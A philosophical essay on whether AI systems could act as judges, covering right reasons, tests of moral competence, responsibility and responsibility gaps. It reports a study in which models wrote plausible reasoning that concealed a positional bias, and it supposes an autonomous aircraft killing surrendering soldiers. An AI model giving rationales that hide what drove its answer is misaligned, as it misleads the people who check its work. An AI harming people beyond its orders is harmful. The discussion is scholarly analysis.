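Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that a machine could pass them all and still have no reasons. His article imagines two judges. The first, a Martian, knows where every particle in the universe is and uses the laws of physics to calculate what ink a human judge's ruling would have left on the page. The second, the Syntax Monster, calculates the same ruling from statistical patterns in everything people have written. Both always get the ruling right, word for word.

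The Martian and the Monster each order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can talk only about particles, and the Monster only about how often certain words occur together. Neither answer addresses whether Tom *ought* to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave. The printed ruling contains legal reasons, but the decision was not based on them. This would not matter if the Monster had replaced an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist's report would rest on correlations too.

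Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets the standard low on purpose. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, and so does a tyrant who rules on a whim, because a rule or a whim is the right sort of answer to Tom's question, even if it is a bad one. He claims that every AI system built on computation and data, now or in the future, only predicts from past correlations. He doesn't claim that machines are unconscious or fail to understand language. When people say that an AI has decided a case, they are speaking metaphorically. The AI has predicted which decision humans would regard as correct, much as a social media moderation system predicts which posts a human moderator would flag.

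This is the weak point of the argument. The Monster is defined as something that only correlates words, but researchers have to find out what a real model does. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that human reasoning emerges from brain processes that are not themselves reasoning, but he replies that the machine's equivalent of those processes is the electricity in its circuits, and that its statistical operations are already the higher level. But there might be a level above the statistics. To predict how a good judgment continues, a model may have to keep track of who promised what to whom, and if that information then determines the ruling, the ruling depends on something very like a reason. AI's part in settling an 87-year-old mathematical problem is also hard to describe as a prediction of what people would say, since no human had said it.

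### Adam's father

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks machines cannot be moral more because of what ethics is than because of how machines work. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) describes Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health if the doctors do everything they can, but if they stop, his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, but he often put his own family first, and he left no instructions. Adam consults an app that very accurately replicates the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He follows the advice and sleeps well.

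Sparrow expects us to find Adam shallow. We would not say this of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage interest, or of one who followed a mechanic's advice about a noise in his engine. Anyone could do the first man's calculation for him. But Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, holds that an ethical dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it. Adam can ask for advice, but he cannot hand over the decision, and if he later regrets it, he will regret what *he* did.

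The value of ethical advice also depends on who gives it. A remark can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss but banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow says the person has moral authority, which the tea towel lacks. He thinks machines lack it too, because they have no lives that could show they understand what they are talking about. Training a model on ethics textbooks doesn't help, because moral authority doesn't come from the words themselves.

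This is persuasive about Adam but less so about the second court, because we do not want a sentence to be personal in the way that Adam's decision is. Adam is choosing as Zack's only child, and his history with his father properly affects what he does. A judge with that sort of connection to a defendant ought to withdraw. If two judges would give the same man different sentences because of the lives they have led, Sunstein would call it noise, and the man would have reason to object. The demand for seriousness does apply to judges as well as to Adam. A judge who typed the facts into an app and went home would be failing at her job, whatever sentence the app produced. But a human judge's duty to take a case seriously does not show that a human must decide it.

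### Testing moral competence

Many people do not find machines' moral advice banal. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of humans, even that of The Ethicist, a column in the New York Times. Sparrow could reply that these people were rating words, and that a saying printed on a tea towel might also be rated highly.

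May does not conclude that the models are moral experts. He co-wrote *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in February 2026, with Haas, Bridgers and Manzini. They distinguish *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This distinction turns the demand for right reasons into something researchers can try to measure, and the paper explains why measuring it is hard.

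A model may do well on a test of moral judgment from memory, because its training data include most of the moral puzzles that philosophers and psychologists have invented, along with the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases, written so that the familiar answer is wrong. Models' answers can also change for morally irrelevant reasons. In one experiment, models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. A good test would therefore repeat each case with changes that matter morally and changes that do not. For example, lying to one's husband is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Moral norms also vary between cultures, so there may be no single set of right answers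 to score against.

Most existing tests do not do this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that researchers define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that the usual test scenarios already pick out the morally important facts, and that few tests check whether a model notices when it needs more information. They found that leading models generally did better than ordinary people on standard scenarios, but several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the important facts among irrelevant details. One would expect this if the models had partly learned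 what ethics questions look like. Developers have since replaced those models, and training might remove the weakness.

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark that grades how a model reasons about a moral problem as well as what it concludes. But asking a model to show its reasoning is of limited help, because the reasoning it writes down may not be what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. This is an example of what Tasioulas calls fool's gold, and a grader who read only the arguments might have given them good marks.

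The evidence refutes one version of the argument from rules, the claim that a machine could never produce moral reasoning that thoughtful people find convincing. If McDowell had meant that, his point would now be false. Whether any model has moral competence is still open. May thinks that current systems lack it but future ones might have it. Even passing every test in the roadmap would show only that a model's answers vary with the right facts. Sparrow could still deny that the answers were the model's own decisions, and no test of outputs would prove him wrong.

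### Stockings

Human beings often fail the same tests. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Like the models that kept choosing A, none of them mentioned position when explaining the choice. Nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

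There is some evidence that judges are also influenced by things they leave out of their written reasons, such as hunger. A 2011 study found that judges decided more harshly when they had gone a long time without food, though other researchers have disputed this.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies to this objection that we know what an AI's decisions rest on, while we can only suspect that human judges decide on some hidden basis. He adds that if human judges have no real reasons either, that discredits human courts but does not justify using AI judges. He is more worried about juries, which give no reasons and whose members may vote the same way for different reasons. He suggests that each juror has her own reasons, or that juries settle only questions of fact. He is not sure that either answer works, and he accepts that his argument may have to exclude jury trials.

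The second man is comparing himself with the first, so the reply that the objection proves too much does not apply. It would be fair if the question were whether machines are good judges. If the first man's judge settled on eighteen months because she was tired and then found respectable reasons for it, the first man did not receive a decision made for the right reasons either, and the second man was treated no worse in this respect.

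Most judges are presumably not like that most of the time. A judge who reads that a man's mother is ill, and takes six months off his sentence because of it, does what the argument from right reasons demands, and we can't be as confident that any present machine does so. But the argument sets a standard for decisions that a human judge can fail to meet and a machine may come close to meeting. The machine is also easier to check, because its engineers can remove the mother from the second man's file and rerun the case in a minute. The first man can only ask his judge why she gave him eighteen months, and she may be sincerely mistaken about her reasons.

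## Responsibility: whether a machine can be answerable or blamed

When the first man asks his judge why she gave him eighteen months, she owes him an answer, even though she may be wrong about her own reasons. Many people who want human judges think no one owes the second man an answer, because only a human being can be responsible for a decision. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "responsible".

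### Four senses of responsibility

The judge in the first court is *causally* responsible for the man's imprisonment, because he would be at home if she had not sentenced him. A storm can be responsible for a flood in the same sense.

She is also *answerable* for the sentence, meaning the man can properly demand her reasons and she stands behind the decision. She has to explain herself even if she did nothing wrong.

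*Accountability* goes further, because someone who is accountable for what she has done is open to blame, sanction or a duty to make amends. If the judge slept through the evidence about the man's sick mother, the man could resent it, the judge would owe him an apology, and a disciplinary panel might reprimand her.

*Legal liability* is whatever the law makes someone pay or suffer, and it often doesn't coincide with the other three. In England and the United States, people generally cannot sue a judge for a bad decision, so a judge can be fully to blame and still owe the defendant no damages. A food company may have to compensate a customer even if it took every care to protect them.

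The machine in the second court caused the man's imprisonment, and a parliament could make it liable by passing a law and giving it money to pay with. The claim that only humans can be responsible must therefore be about answerability and accountability. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use "accountable" differently, calling an agent accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, whatever its intentions. *Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) rejects this usage. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders's sense is close to causal responsibility, and nobody needs to deny that a machine can have that.

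### What a responsible agent needs

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant defines a person as a being to whom we can impute actions, and a thing as something to which we can impute nothing. To impute an action to someone is to regard her as its author, or free cause, so we do not impute a broken window to the hailstone that broke it. This definition makes responsibility central to being a person, but it does not mention human beings. Anyone who wants to exclude machines therefore has to explain what authorship requires that machines lack.

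The usual answers can be put together into an argument:

1. Whoever passes a serious sentence ought to be answerable for it to the person sentenced, and accountable if it was wrongly passed.
2. To be answerable, a being must control its decision, understand what is at stake, and be able to commit itself to what it decides.
3. To be accountable, it must also be something that blame or punishment can reach.
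4. Only human beings meet all these conditions.
5. So there is a reason for human beings to pass serious sentences.

This is a process reason, since a machine could fail the conditions and still get every sentence right.

Control is the easiest condition of responsibility for a machine to meet. A judge forced to sign an order at gunpoint is not answerable for it, but nobody is threatening a machine that passes sentence, and its decision depends on the contents of the case file. Véliz objects that algorithms could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input, but the same may be true of a judge, given her brain and the evidence.

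More troublingly, the ministry could change the machine's instructions overnight to make it harsher on fraud, and the machine might not detect the change. If someone could do the same to the human judge by hypnosis, we would hesitate to blame her for the next day's sentences. But a country could restrict access to the machine's instructions, much as it protects judges from ministers by guaranteeing their tenure and pay.

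### The trodden hand

The most influential modern account of blame comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observes that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of contempt. You will resent it only in the second case, though, because people care a great deal about the attitudes behind what others do to them. Strawson called responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness *reactive attitudes*. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) describes them as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show one another.

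On this account, blame is more than a way of improving behaviour. Strawson accepts that blame and punishment can make people behave better, but he denies that this is the right sort of basis for those practices as we understand them. Developers who adjust a machine after a bad ruling are improving its behaviour, but it would be odd to say they were blaming it.

Strawson distinguishes two kinds of plea. Someone who says "She didn't know" or "She was pushed" is asking us not to resent an injury, though she remains someone we could resent on another occasion. Someone who says "He's only a child" is asking us to see the person himself differently. We may then take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude* towards him, treating him as someone to manage, cure or train. Most people probably take this attitude to machines. If the second man found that the machine had overlooked his mother's illness,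 he might be furious, but it would make more sense for him to report a fault than to expect an apology.

Most people may take this attitude without being right to. People already thank chatbots and lose their tempers with them, and a machine surely wouldn't become responsible just because enough people resented it. In course material on Strawson, the Open University tentatively suggests that the capacity for free choice might justify the reactive attitudes. It admits that this threatens to reopen the debate about free will that Strawson hoped to get beyond. Mason's description suggests the narrower question of whether a machine could have a will towards anyone. If resentment responds to ill will or indifference, it is misplaced when its target has no such will.

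### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that algorithms cannot. In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences at all. Véliz imagines a *moral zombie*, which gives to charity and betrays its friends as people do, but never feels sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in the tasks they have taken over from us, and that neither can be a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

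1. A responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel values anything.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms are not responsible agents.

Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving. Véliz says an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. She doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, and by the same reasoning a judge need not have been to prison.

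Véliz admits she cannot prove the fourth premise, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms feel. The third premise is more open to dispute. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we would still blame one of them who kept standing on the woman's foot after she complained. Véliz can explain this, because such a person still feels fear and disappointment, and so knows what it is for something to be bad for someone.

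Her example of psychopaths supports her argument less well. They can be highly intelligent, but Véliz thinks they cannot appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy. Yet psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, which is all she means by *sentience*. If she is right about them, sentience is not enough for moral understanding, but the example doesn't show that sentience is necessary for it. Courts also regularly convict psychopaths, and few people think they should all go free.

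Véliz's 2021 claim that people can only program an algorithm, and cannot persuade it with good reasons, has dated. A language model today will often revise its answer when a user points out a fact it missed, and it may refuse a task on moral grounds. Véliz could reply that the model still doesn't care about any of this, but then her case rests almost entirely on feeling, which a defendant cannot observe in a machine and can only infer in a judge.

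Her point about punishment is stronger. She writes that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only a being that values it. Apologies raise a similar problem. According to Strawson, a person who asks for forgiveness acknowledges having shown an attitude that others could properly resent, and repudiates it. The machine can print an apology to the second man, but if it never had any attitude towards him, it has nothing to repudiate.

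### Three commitments

Tasioulas bases answerability on commitment and does not mention feeling. He imagines a machine whose rulings agree with the law and actually result from legal reasons, and argues that it would still differ from a human judge. The judge makes commitments at three levels: to the law, as a set of standards that give her and the litigants reasons to act; to applying the law faithfully, in general and in each case; and to the particular verdict, as the one the law supports.

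The judge could have withheld any of these commitments. She could resign if she came to think the country's sentencing laws were unjust. If she were tempted to bend the law for a likeable defendant, she could decide not to, and if she were wavering between twelve months and eighteen, she would have to settle on a figure. Tasioulas says that because she makes these commitments for herself, she can take responsibility for the sentence, and the man she sentences can hold her responsible for it.

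Tasioulas thinks having such a judge is valuable in itself. As evidence, he points out that a litigant who loses and vehemently disagrees with the verdict may still value that the judge took responsibility for it. He thinks this is partly why people go to court even when they expect to lose. Such litigants might also be hoping for a surprise or want to be heard in public, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But it seems to count against Volokh's view that a judge's sense of responsibility is only a means to good rulings.

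According to Tasioulas, a machine cannot stand back and decide whether to commit itself to a legal system. In an earlier article, he denied that AI systems can reason, as people can, about which final ends to pursue. People do answer for designing and installing the machine, but he regards this as a different relationship. A judge answers to one defendant for one sentence, while the designers answer to everyone the system affects, often for rulings they did not foresee.

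Even if a language model can criticise a legal system and decline to serve in one, being answerable also requires a commitment that lasts. If the judge says that she stands by the eighteen-month sentence, the man can ask her about it next year. If she has since given a similar offender twelve months, she should explain the difference, and she may admit that she was wrong. A model often keeps no memory of a case unless somebody stores one for it. Hundreds of copies may be hearing cases at the same time, and the ministry may replace them all within a year. The system running when the man returns could read his file and defend the sentence, but it would be like a new judge defending a predecessor's ruling.

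This is a good reason to doubt that present models can commit themselves to a verdict, but it depends on how people currently build and run them, not on anything every machine must lack.

### The ferry company

The philosopher Christian List argues that we already hold some non-human agents responsible, namely companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed fitting. List thinks the law should have treated the company itself as responsible.

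List argues that a company is more than a name for the people in it. It can be an agent in its own right, because it has something like beliefs and goals and can act on them, and its beliefs may differ from those of its members. Suppose a ferry company has three directors and a rule that a ship is fit to sail if, and only if, its doors are sound, its crew is rested and its lifeboats are in order. The directors vote on each point, and the company applies its rule to the results.

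| | Doors sound? | Crew rested? | Lifeboats in order? | Fit to sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company concludes that the ship is fit to sail, although every director thinks it is not. If the directors had also voted on whether the ship was fit to sail, the company would have accepted all three conditions and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. List cites formal results showing that groups in general may be unable to keep their views consistent if they take their view on each question from their members' views on that question.

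Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility, since a cat is an agent too. List adds that a responsible agent must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, have the information it needs, and control its choice. He thinks well-run companies can meet these conditions. Many have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge what they do by giving them reasons, which makes them what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "conversable".

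None of these conditions requires being human or having feelings. List suggests that a company is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, so corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility. He did not claim that any AI system in 2021 was conversable, but he saw no barrier in principle.

### A company with nobody in it

Companies, though, have people behind them, and perhaps a company can be responsible only because of those people. When the ferry company answers a bereaved family, a person writes the letter, and somebody at the company knows what it is to lose a child. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, supposedly complained that a corporation has no soul to be damned and no body to be kicked, but its directors and shareholders have both.

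List considers this objection. He accepts that an organisation may respond to moral reasons only because some of its members do, but he thinks it doesn't matter how the organisation comes to respond. An AI system would simply need some other mechanism for doing so.

To test this reply, imagine that the ferry company gradually replaces its people with software that feels nothing, starting with the crew and ending with the ethics committee, the directors and the owners. The company writes to bereaved families as thoughtfully as before and pays compensation as promptly. If List is right, and the software has the capacities he requires, the company is still just as responsible.

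Its legal liability need not have changed. Whether it is still answerable depends on whether the software can stand by the statements in the letters. But blame no longer seems to have a target, because nobody is left who could be ashamed of the sinking or feel the loss of the money. The objection seems right about accountability, at least in the full sense that includes blame, but less clearly so about answerability. The comparison can also be used against List. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom he cites, argue that neither robots nor groups can be morally responsible. Someone who agrees with them could say that what we call a company's responsibility is only liability.

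The law can make a machine liable for damage without settling whether it can be answerable or blamed. Companies are *legal persons* that can own property, make contracts and go to court, but nobody thinks a statute makes them persons in Kant's sense. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, which would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. This status would help to decide who pays, but it might not make a machine any better able to answer for a sentence it handed down.

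List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself can bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because such AI is technically hard to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap in responsibility only if we have independent grounds for holding a group responsible. That is a problem for List's theory, but not for the second man if all he wants is compensation for a wrongful sentence. The state could pay him, as it might if a human judge had wrongly imprisoned him.

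### What later machines might have

A later machine might meet more of the conditions. It could keep a continuous memory of its cases, revise its own standards after criticism and refuse an appointment. It could then return to the second man's sentence after a year and either defend it or admit a mistake. Tasioulas's argument covers AI as we know it and more general systems that would still pursue goals set by others. His reason for denying that a machine could commit itself would not apply to one that could examine and change its ultimate goals.

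It is harder to say whether any machine will have feelings. People already disagree about whether present models have *moral status*, meaning that how we treat them matters for their own sake. List thought that consciousness might give AI systems a claim to a stronger status than companies have, but he considered conscious AI very hypothetical. Moral status is also different from responsibility, since a baby has moral status but is responsible for nothing. If a model could suffer, punishing it might be more than a show, but we would still have to ask whether it understood what it had done.

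The claim that only humans can be responsible is therefore too strong if it means that being human is itself a requirement. It may have seemed obvious because there were no other candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of moral responsibility usually describe human agents, and philosophers had little need to ask which human features mattered. The claim is much more plausible if it is about the machines we have now, because there is little reason to think that blame can affect them, and it is doubtful that they can commit themselves to a verdict.

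So the second man can fairly complain that his judge does not answer to him for his eighteen months. He would have to drop that complaint if the ministry replaced the machine with one that remembered him, stood by its ruling and could come to regret it.

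## Whether handing over a decision leaves no one responsible

A slide in a 1979 IBM presentation stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that a computer must never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces this inference. The conclusion follows only if handing a decision to a computer leaves no one else accountable for it. An oven timer cannot be accountable for a burnt cake, but that is no reason for cooks to stop using timers, because the cook is accountable.

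Suppose the machine in the second court overlooks a letter about a defendant's sick mother and gives him two years instead of eighteen months. The human judge makes such mistakes just as often, so the risk of a mistake is no reason to prefer either court. But a defendant can blame the human judge if she was careless, whereas if the machine makes the mistake, he has to look to the engineers who built it or the ministry that installed it. They may say, perhaps truthfully, that they did nothing wrong.

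### Machines that learn

A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias introduced the term in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, a paper about machines that learn. He starts from the principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.

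With ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and by using it as directed she accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same division applies to products as simple as a candle. A man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

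Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how hard each kind of terrain was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after reaching Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so this error doesn't show that anybody built it badly.

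Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, so he concluded that it had to face the gap. But he accepted that some losses have no culprit even when the machine does not learn. Suppose a technician steers the Mars vehicle by radio, each signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle is lost in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and everybody shares the cost. A responsibility gap differs from such bad luck because someone *should* be responsible. It is easier to believe that someone should be responsible for a killing or a wrongful imprisonment than for a lost vehicle.

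Unlike the Mars vehicle, most language models do not keep learning from each case. Their developers still cannot foresee everything a model will do, because they did not write its behaviour line by line. Matthias's argument depends on little more than this unpredictability.

### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks the same question about killing. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Its sensors worked, its orders were clear, and it had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the killing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whom we could try when an AI does it.

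The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns from experience and makes its own choices may do things its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

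A commander who uses an autonomous weapon knows there is some risk that it will attack the wrong target. When a shell lands off target, we hold the officer who ordered the shelling responsible, and armies prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow objects that this ignores what is supposed to be special about these weapons, which is that the commander's orders influence what they do but do not determine it. The more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for the choice.

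Sparrow, like Véliz, thinks we can punish a machine only if it can feel, and he adds that its suffering would have to move us. If we punished an aircraft for dropping a bomb and later discovered that another had dropped it, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished. He doesn't believe machines will ever meet this condition. If one did, armies would lose a main reason for wanting it, because its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

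Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army that ignores this condition treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong, because if one carried out a massacre, either nobody would be held responsible or the army would punish an officer for something she did not control.

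Sparrow seems to treat the aircraft in this story as more like a person when he is excusing the humans than when he is excusing the machine. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that how credible the gap is depends on how autonomous the robots really are. If the aircraft bombed the soldiers out of revenge, one of the motives Sparrow suggests, it is hard to see why it isn't a war criminal. If it merely followed some pattern that nobody had noticed in its training, the attack looks more like a stray shell, and the officer should answer for it as she would for a shell. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that such machines have fairly sophisticated agency but denies that they act independently of people. He prefers to see them as collaborating with the humans who direct and supervise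 them, and to hold those humans responsible.

Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon, like a child soldier, can be too independent to be a mere tool and still not be responsible. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but he doesn't understand enough to be responsible for them. This shows that the combination is possible, but it does less to excuse the commander. Most people would think worse of her because she had armed children, and would not accept "I couldn't control them" as a defence. However, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 for recruiting and using child soldiers, not for each thing they did. Sparrow could similarly say that a commander who is to blame for sending the aircraft is still not to blame for the attack on the soldiers it bombed.

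### The wish to punish

Compensation is the easiest part of the problem. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, points out that the law can make manufacturers pay without proof of fault, or set up an insurance fund. Either would compensate the soldiers' families but leave them with no one to punish.

Danaher cites evidence that people look for a culprit after a harm and want the punishment to fit the culprit's guilt, even when they claim to favour punishment for other purposes, such as deterrence. As robots cause more harm, there will more often be no one who deserves the punishment people want. The robot is not culpable, and its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk of it. Even if the makers bear some guilt, it may be divided among so many people that no one's share comes close to the seriousness of the harm. Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution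 gap*.

This is a gap between what people want and what anyone deserves. Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution may see no problem, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. But people with an unsatisfied wish to punish may find a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. They might also become more willing to listen to critics of retribution. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) applies a debunking argument to the intuitions behind the wish. If we should distrust those intuitions, the families' anger is a weak reason to put a human in the cockpit. But a mother who no longer wants anyone to suffer for her son's death may still want to know why he died.

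### From the gap to a human decision

The argument from responsibility gaps to a human decision-maker can now be set out as follows:

1. When a grave decision wrongs someone, somebody ought to be responsible for it.
2. A machine cannot be responsible for its decisions.
3. If a machine is autonomous enough, the people who built it and put it to use are not responsible for its decisions either.
4. So leaving grave decisions to such a machine creates responsibility gaps.
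5. It is wrong to create responsibility gaps.
6. If a human being makes the decision, somebody is responsible for it.
7. So human beings ought to make grave decisions.

Whether the argument works depends partly on what "responsible" means. If it means open to blame, the sixth premise is too generous to human judges. A judge who listens carefully to an honest but mistaken witness may send the wrong person to prison without anyone being to blame. She is still answerable, because the prisoner can ask her why she believed the witness. So the argument is stronger if it is about answerability, although most examples philosophers use are about blame.

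The premise that it is wrong to create such gaps also has a strong and a weak version. Sparrow holds the strong version, making responsibility a condition that any just war must meet. On the weak version, a gap is only a reason against using a machine, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

### Looking harder for someone to blame

Many philosophers think the builders and users can still be responsible. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2018 that our everyday concepts of responsibility are robust enough to deal with new technology. One of those concepts is *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. An engineer may not be able to predict what an aircraft will do, but she can predict that it will sometimes surprise her, so she ought to find out how it responds to people who are surrendering before anyone sends it to war. Another concept is *command responsibility*,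 under which commanders answer for their troops' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not act.

Under these concepts, more people are culpable in Sparrow's case than he suggests. If the aircraft had attacked surrendering soldiers in tests and the commander used it anyway, she was reckless, and the aircraft's autonomy does not excuse her. But if years of careful testing had gone perfectly, nobody would have been negligent, and convicting the commander would look unjust. Danaher gives the example of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unfair, and later versions of the doctrine are less strict. Danaher worries that applying a strict version to robot makers would be unfair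 too, and might discourage them from building machines that save lives, such as safer cars.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology doesn't create a responsibility gap. According to Danaher's summary, Tigard thinks that if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible for it. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand one. On this view, once we have cleared the engineers and the commander, the soldiers' families should see the bombing as a terrible accident, like a landslide.

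But nobody arranges for a landslide to determine who dies. Suppose an army divided the planning of an attack among twenty clerks so that none of them knew enough to be at fault. The families of those killed could not fairly blame any clerk, but they could complain about whoever divided the work, especially if the purpose was to protect the army from complaints. They could make the same complaint about officials who gave the decision to an aircraft, knowing that nobody would answer for what it did. Those officials would be responsible for creating a gap in responsibility. This supports both Tigard's claim that there is usually a human to hold responsible and Sparrow's claim that it is wrong to create the gap.

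In other cases the responsibility gap is only apparent. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it *agency laundering* when someone uses a technology to obscure their own responsibility and prevent others from demanding an account. Danaher describes one of their examples, Facebook's reluctance to accept responsibility for antisemitic advertisements that its automated system had facilitated. A company that does this is still responsible, but it benefits if the public believes that no one is.

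### Volunteering to be responsible

Perhaps someone could choose to fill the responsibility gap. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. A general who did this before the aircraft took off would have agreed to take the blame for the soldiers' deaths.

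Agreeing to this is probably not enough. If a mother offers to take the punishment for her son's burglary, a court could lock her up, but that would not make her a burglar. Similarly, the general's promise may make it fair to dismiss her, and it would give her a strong reason to be careful about which weapons she uses, but it cannot make her someone who chose to kill surrendering soldiers.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, makes the more modest proposal that people can take on answerability without taking on blame. He compares this to consent. A patient can make an operation permissible by agreeing to it, and similarly, certain people could make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they are, even after it has happened. Kiener (2025) develops the idea in a book that also defends *strict moral answerability*, or answerability without fault. The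 book starts from a puzzle about a lorry driver. In the best-known version, by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame him, but we would think badly of him if he behaved as if he were just a bystander.

The proposal works fairly well for Sparrow's case. The general can meet the families, tell them why she sent a weapon capable of this, answer their questions and ground the other aircraft. But she cannot tell them why she decided to kill their sons, because she didn't decide that. She could read them the reasons recorded in the aircraft's log, but those were not her reasons, and she may find them appalling. The proposal also depends on someone being willing to answer for what the weapon does, so an army that wanted to rely on it would have to make that willingness a condition of command.

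### Gaps that might be welcome

Some philosophers accept that machines create responsibility gaps but deny that this is always bad. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, considers a doctor who must choose which of two patients to save, as some doctors did when ventilators were short during the Covid-19 pandemic. He calls such a choice *tragic* because whichever patient she saves, she fails the other, whom she also had a duty to save. She can tell herself that there was no real conflict, pass the choice to someone else, or make it and live with it. Passing it to another person also passes on the distress, as when Facebook's content moderators watch traumatic material so that other people don't have to.

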